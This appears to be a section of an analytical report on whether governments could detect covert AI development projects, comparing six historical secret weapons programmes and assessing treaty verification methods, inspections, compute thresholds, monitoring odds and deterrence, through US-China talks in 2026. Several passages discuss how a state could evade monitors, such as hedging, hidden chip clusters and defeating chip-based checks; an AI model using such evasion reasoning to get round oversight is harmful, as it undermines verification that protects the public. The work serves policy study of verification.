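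This case is the closest to a covert AI project, because the work used commercial parts and took place in a country full of legitimate chip companies. But unlike software research, it had a physical product the size of a factory floor.

### The six programmes compared

| Programme | Size | How long it stayed hidden | Trace that exposed it | Who read the trace | What others missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
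| Manhattan Project | about 130,000 people at its peak | from Moscow, hardly at all; from the public, about three years | spies' reports; silence in journals | Soviet intelligence; Flyorov | German physicists didn't expect a bomb |
| Biopreparat and the military sites | about 65,000 people | about 16 years | a defector | British intelligence | a test island photographed in 1957; the 1979 anthrax deaths |
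| Iraq's biological programme | about 500 people | about 12 years, with suspicions from the late 1980s | import records, then a defector | UN inspectors | a dedicated production plant |
| Natanz | underground halls for about 50,000 machines | one to two years | satellite images and purchases; exiles' announcement | American analysts; a private institute | the exiles got its purpose wrong |
| Al-Kibar | one reactor | about six years | photographs from inside | Israeli and American intelligence | analysts had found the building but couldn't identify it |
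| China's lithography prototype | thousands of engineers in the wider effort | about six years | people with knowledge of the project | Reuters | public forecasts were years too pessimistic about China |

All six programmes left traces, which supports the trace premise. The evidence for the recognition premise is much weaker. Analysts had photographed the Soviet test island for 32 years before Pasechnik defected, and they took at least a year to learn what the building at al-Kibar was.

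People and paperwork did more than instruments to expose these programmes. A defector or another source with inside knowledge was decisive in at least four of the six cases, and in Iraq import records revealed part of the programme before a defector revealed the rest. Instruments mattered most at Natanz, where analysts combined satellite images with information about purchases, though private researchers had to hear about the site before they could find it. Instruments were often most useful for confirming what a person had already told analysts, as happened after the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk.

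A programme's size seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The Soviet programme had about 130 times as many people as Iraq's but stayed hidden longer. How tightly the state controlled its people and whether foreigners could visit may have mattered more, though six cases are too few to separate these effects.

### The programmes nobody found

A list of exposed programmes leaves out those that are still secret. An analyst who compiled such a list in 1988 would have had no reliable account of Biopreparat, which was then at its height, and would have concluded that large secret programmes come to light faster than they do.

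*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest systems for checking nuclear treaties have had no "known" major failures, but that weaker earlier systems repeatedly missed undeclared sites, most importantly in Iraq's clandestine nuclear programme. The weapons programmes behind the undeclared sites either became known or ended before they produced a bomb. This is reassuring only about the programmes Baker could count, which exclude any that were never discovered.

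South Africa is a partial exception to the rule that secrets come out through mistakes or betrayal. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and announced this in 1993. Other countries had long suspected a programme but didn't know how far it had got until then. If the government had kept quiet and destroyed its records, the world might still be unsure.

The list also leaves out some early detections. If an intelligence agency finds a project in its first year and quietly persuades the government to stop, the episode may stay classified for decades. Hibbs's report on Natanz suggests that a project may be discovered before the public learns of it. The two omissions don't necessarily cancel out, and nobody knows which is larger.

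GCHQ's and IBM's secret discoveries in cryptography also suggest that the six cases overstate how well outsiders detect secret programmes, because those discoveries needed no physical work and came out only when insiders chose to talk.

### How a covert AI project would differ

Nuclear weapons need materials that have few other uses. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. The final assembly of a bomb is much harder to see. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that it can take place in small laboratories or scattered facilities, so monitors have concentrated on the production of the materials. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since only a few factories make them. But a finished chip gives off nothing distinctive, and a project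 can use it for years without ordering more.

Allison and Herzog also observe that detection methods tend to improve in jumps after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991 led to wider inspection powers, and the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's smuggling network led to better analysis of trade and shipping records. Commercial technology that could help evade detection improves more steadily. Nobody has yet exposed a large covert AI project, so anyone looking for one would have few lessons from earlier AI cases to draw on.

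AI's shorter timescale may be an even bigger problem. The al-Kibar reactor took six years to build, and a bomb would have taken longer still, so analysts could spend about two years getting from a region of Syria to photographs of the reactor and still give warning in time. Anthropic estimates that Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading about a quarter of it in six months. If a covert AI project moved at a similar speed, a two-year investigation might end far too late for its findings to be useful.

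The equipment also has many ordinary uses. Inspectors in Iraq faced the same problem, and they compared what the country had bought with what it could plausibly need. Grunewald similarly compares chip orders in Thailand with the country's data centre capacity. This method works best when legitimate demand is small and stable, as it was in Iraqi hospitals. Legitimate demand for AI chips is enormous and rising, so a company with twice as many as it seems to need can say it expects more customers next year, which may be true.

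## What monitoring can and cannot establish

Suppose monitors have watched a country for a year and found no sign of a covert AI project. How reassuring that is depends mainly on how likely they were to notice one if it existed.

In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a covert project. Over a year, its monitors raise a false alarm about 5% of rivals that have no project. Of 1,000 such rivals, 100 would have a project and 900 would not, and the monitors would raise no alarm about 855 of those 900. If the monitors detect 80% of real projects, they miss 20, so about 2% of the rivals that trigger no alarm (20 of 875) have a project. If they detect only 20%, they miss 80, and the share rises to about 9%, so a year without an alarm only slightly lowers the government's initial estimate of 10%.

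More years of finding nothing may not lower the chance that a covert project exists by much, because monitors who overlook a small site in the first year will probably overlook it in the fifth for the same reason. If each year's search were independent, five years without a detection by the weaker monitors would lower that chance to between 4 and 5%.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. A government that began at 50% would still put the chance of a covert project at 17% after the better monitors had reported nothing for a year. Two allies could therefore read the same reports and disagree about whether to worry, without either making a mistake.

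The example also assumes that the government knows how good its monitors are, but nobody knows this for AI. The government could test them by hiding some facilities and counting how many they found. If they found eight out of ten, their true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 45% to 97%, and the result would only apply to rivals who were no better at hiding facilities than the testers.

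### Detection in time

Monitors also have to find a project early enough for someone to act. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay by the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon, describes the core purpose of the International Atomic Energy Agency as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, and within a year if it would first need a lot more processing.

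AI has no agreed equivalent of either number, because nobody knows how much compute is enough to be dangerous or how long a project would take to turn it into a dangerous system. If the better monitors made half of their discoveries too late, they would expose only 40% of projects in time. The chance that a project existed even though they had found nothing by the deadline would then be about 7% instead of 2%.

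A state can also shorten the warning time without hiding anything. Allison and Herzog describe the political scientist Vipin Narang's three routes to a nuclear weapon. A state can hide its programme, sprint for a bomb in the open, or hedge by legally building up the necessary skills and equipment while putting off the decision to build a weapon.

Hedging would be easy in AI, because a country could build huge data centres to serve ordinary customers. A million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a day and a half. A real training run would take longer, but probably still less time than two governments would need to resolve a dispute about what was happening. The country could obey every rule until the day it expelled the monitors, so their reports of compliance could be accurate up to that day.

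### Checking the chips that monitors know about

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. It divides the job into four tasks. Monitors have to confirm that a declared model came from the training its owner describes, and that it has the properties the rules require. They also have to account for all the work that known data centres do, and confirm that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

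The paper proposes six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Can it help before monitors know where the chips are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips record their own work | hard to secure; older chips may need replacing | only if the hidden chips have the features |
| Network taps | devices copy the data passing between chips | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | no |
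| Power meters and other sensors | monitors compare declared work with what the chips physically did | needs separate computers that both sides trust | no |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations in confidence | depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | yes |
| Interviews | inspectors question staff | some people lie well | yes, if inspectors know whom to ask |
| National intelligence | agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | other countries can't easily check the findings | yes |

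A data centre's owner would declare what its chips had been doing, and the taps would provide a separate record. A small cluster trusted by both countries would rerun a random sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. Inspectors would use power meters to check whether those jobs accounted for all the electricity the chips used. If 1% of the owner's records were false, rerunning 300 jobs would give inspectors about a 95% chance of sampling at least one. The trusted cluster could be set to report only whether the records matched, so inspectors would never see the model or its data.

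Chip-based monitoring still has many unsolved engineering problems. For example, the same model can give slightly different answers when run twice, so an honest mismatch is hard to distinguish from a false record. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based layers until research is much further along. The three layers that rely on people need far less preparation.

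Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". If each had a separate 50% chance of exposing a violation, someone cheating at a declared data centre would escape all six less than 2% of the time. A project with its own hidden chips would mostly face only the three layers that rely on people, and would escape them 12.5% of the time. Even that is optimistic, because whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying often all depend on somebody who knows the secret being willing to talk.

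In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led group (Harack, Trager and colleagues) reaches a similar view of what is possible now. They rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, but could verify rules on what data centres compute only after the five years. The five-year effort depends on fitting special hardware in data centres and building a neutral data centre that both sides have checked.

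Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, the rules have to cover small data centres, which satellites are worst at finding, as well as big ones. They think outside observation can reveal the broad shape of a country's AI effort, such as how much computing and power capacity it is building, but is of limited use for learning what the computers do.

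### Inspectors instead of new technology

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments needn't wait five years. It proposes that the United States and China place human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the buildings, question staff and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. Many companies already keep these records for their own purposes, so giving inspectors access could be fairly simple.

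For known companies, inspection is probably the strongest option available soon. It doesn't require a new kind of chip if inspectors can read the list of running jobs and ask an engineer about the biggest one. They could also enforce subtler rules than a meter could, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research unsupervised.

The essay is less convincing about projects outside those companies. It says auditing the chip suppliers would let both countries measure the world's stock of chips with confidence and compare the total with what each had declared. That might work for chips made after an agreement began, but published estimates of how many existing chips could escape a search go as high as hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. Inspectors at OpenAI or DeepSeek would learn about a government project elsewhere only if it used the company's staff, methods or computers.

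### A draft treaty with compute thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out what a strict regime might require. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

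The ban would have covered many models that people already use, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The draft sets the limit low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

At the same 40% of top speed, sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own without monitoring, would reach the monitored size in nine days and the banned size in about two and a half years. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would reach the banned size in a day and a half. The thresholds could therefore restrain a small group even without close monitoring, but they would restrain a government only if it couldn't hide a site that fills a medium-sized building.

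A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2026 is still far behind the leaders. The hidden site would need months or years to get from there to anything that worried its rivals, so monitors would have more than a day and a half to find it. Nobody can say how much more, since better methods would shorten the time.

Small runs can produce better methods. The experiments in the original transformer paper used 1/250 of the compute at which a run would require approval. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Monitors would then have the harder job of checking what people are thinking about and trying out. The institute believes its scheme would work if governments adopted it today, but says advances in AI could weaken it.

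### Which methods could catch a project with no laboratory?

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves and five to declared chips. Three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Only eight are meant for covert projects, and one of those consists of leaders telling their own officials that cheating is a serious offence.

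None of the eight methods requires the project to have a laboratory. They include whistleblowers, intelligence work, interviews with researchers and officials, lie detectors, and searches under an international warrant. Researchers write down ideas and results because the work is too hard to do otherwise, so a search would probably find some of these records if inspectors knew which office to search. Lie detectors are a weak tool because scientists haven't established that they work for screening, although the CIA and NSA require all their staff to take the tests.

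Investigators could also pose as recruiters for a secret project or as customers who want to rent chips for one. These sting operations would work better against small groups than against a government that has its own chips and vets its own recruits.

Reviewing the code of large training runs would also make covert research less useful. A hidden team with a few hundred chips might discover a better training method and then want a much bigger cluster to use it. Under an agreement, inspectors would monitor nearly all the big clusters, and Scher suggests that they check the code of every large training run for unpublished methods. The team could then use its discovery only on its own chips. The review would achieve nothing if the team had enough chips of its own.

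A company that broke the rules inside its own declared data centre would run a much higher risk of being caught. Inspectors could work there permanently, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could search the company's code and its AI models' conversations for forbidden research. With different search terms, similar software might have detected something like the attack on HAWK, which left almost nothing for outsiders to see. AI companies already scan their customers' requests for prohibited uses. Scher thinks they could fairly easily scan for AI research too, but that it would be very difficult to prove to a foreign inspector that the scan covers everything.

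Small groups with a few machines are the hardest to find, so Scher's best answer is to limit their resources. If AI does the research, a group needs both unmonitored chips and a copy of a capable model. An agreement could keep such models from spreading, or stop companies from training them, for example by limiting code to 5% of the training data. But Scher doubts that company security would keep out a well-resourced state, and once somebody has published or stolen a model's weights, inspectors can't recover every copy.

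Scher warns that governments could use intrusive monitoring methods to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. This risk is low for whistleblower programmes but high for a permanent record of every researcher's screen.

### Watching laboratories, DNA orders and robot factories

Governments could also monitor the places where an AI project would test or make physical things. This would give some warning before someone used AI to produce a molecule or a fleet of robots, because orders for DNA or joint motors would come before the proteins or robots. If the finished product is the main danger, even a few weeks' notice could be valuable.

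Laboratory monitoring would give little warning of the AI itself, which has to exist before it can design anything for a laboratory to make. A project that writes software, finds security flaws or improves its own training methods might never place a laboratory order. Suppose laboratory monitors flag 5% of countries with a covert AI project and also 5% of countries without one. If a government starts with a 10% estimate that a country has such a project, its estimate should stay at 10% whether or not the monitors flag that country.

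Test results could be more revealing than orders. If 12% of a typical customer's protein designs bind to their targets, but one unknown customer consistently gets 60%, the testing company has evidence that this customer has an unusually good design tool. However, the targets might just be easy, and testing companies have promised their customers confidentiality.

Existing treaties provide little to build on. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no system for verifying that members comply. Members spent six years negotiating one, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would put commercial and defence secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. Members have agreed to report yearly on some of their laboratories, but many don't, and nobody checks the reports that are sent.

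The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter. Inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants, and any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse. Scher offers challenge inspections as a model for AI but notes that no member has ever requested one, even though members have publicly accused one another of keeping or using chemical weapons. An accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and naming exactly the right building might reveal how it knew. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but we can't assume that governments would use a similar right in an AI treaty.

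### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they also differed over other matters. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

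Daley regards the numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each side could accept. Neither came from a calculation. If seismographs had recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and one had been a test, seven random inspections would have had a 14% chance of finding it, and three would have had a 6% chance. Inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so the real odds would have been better. Even a modest chance of exposure might have deterred a government with a lot to lose.

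The two countries ended up banning the tests they could detect from outside, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An AI agreement could be narrowed in the same way to cover large declared data centres but not research on small clusters. It might still be worth having, but it would leave a covert project free to do the work that is hardest to detect.

Inspections also give the inspectors a chance to spy. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is one reason arms control is rare. A state has to show enough to prove it is complying, but what it shows may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. In AI, a record detailed enough to rule out secret training might also reveal which military systems run in a building and how heavily the armed forces rely on them.

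Better technology won't necessarily remove doubts about compliance. Daley argues that as AI improves the analysis of monitoring data, inspectors will catch more violations but learn more that is unrelated to the agreement. The inspected country will then want to share less data, which will leave more doubt about its compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand stricter inspections.

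AI Frontiers replies that inspectors would do the companies little harm, because the companies' secrets already leak through hacking and staff who change jobs. This argument is reasonable for commercial secrets but much weaker for a data centre that serves an army.

Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without limiting them. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing. The leading country might refuse if it expected its lead to become permanent, since a warning would only help its rival react.

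Panda and McKeon warn against judging verification by the worst case. American planners never stopped fearing a surprise Soviet attack, and governments find it harder to set such fears aside when the possible harm is greater. In the example with a 10% starting chance, a government that insisted on getting the chance of a hidden project below 0.1% would need monitors that catch more than 99% of projects. Nobody has evidence that such monitors exist. Even perfect monitors would not satisfy a government that treats a lack of evidence as proof of good concealment, as American analysts did with Iraq.

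### Deterrence without good observation

Some strategists would rather rely on threats than on inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* was published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. States could escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks to bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already restrains the great powers.

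The scheme would work best against an enormous data centre in a known location, because rivals can watch it and know what to attack. But a state that took the threat seriously would have most reason to choose a well-hidden project, against which the scheme would work worst.

False alarms matter far more to a state that would attack suspected projects than to an inspector, who would only waste a journey. In the same example, monitors who spot 80% of real projects would raise 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about 36% of alarms would be wrong. With monitors who spot only 20%, about 69% would be wrong. A state that attacked after every alarm would therefore hit a data centre with no covert project at least a third of the time, perhaps in a country with nuclear weapons.

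Defenders of the scheme can argue that states would look for more evidence before attacking. That would reduce the errors, but Jason Ross Arnold warns that states may not have enough time. A state could also begin with sabotage that does little damage and is easy to deny. If the victim didn't notice, the sabotage would slow the project without deterring anyone.

The threat of a mistaken attack gives an innocent state a good reason to accept inspections. AI Frontiers treats sabotage as the fallback if either country refuses to let inspectors in. Refusal would be only a weak warning sign, because a state might refuse simply to protect its military secrets.

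### Where things stood in late 2026

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but they have not agreed to verify anything. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries decided at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Former US officials told Chow that such talks would help Washington understand China's progress and weaknesses, so the meetings could themselves be a modest source of information.

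In September Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing uses "AI". Both statements describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. The summit produced no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

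Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on AI in weapons only to a very limited extent today, and still only to a limited extent after five years of serious effort.

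None of these commitments, as published, requires either country to declare a data centre, count its chips or admit an inspector. The incident channel could still prevent a disaster, because a government that spotted a suspicious building could ask about it before taking drastic action. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed the treaty that did not ban underground nuclear tests.

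Verification technology is at the prototype stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system that taps the network of a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns some of the work to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment and invited a government-funded team to try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. These results should be more informative than either company's own assessment, because a company that sells verification has an interest in sounding optimistic. Both projects involve chips whose location is already known, so neither tests whether monitoring can find hidden ones.

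Panda and McKeon want experts to do the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification specialists. A good precedent is from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each to compare their methods. The two countries' 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force in 1990. The closest equivalent in the current US-China talks is a plan to compare how each country tests advanced models before release.
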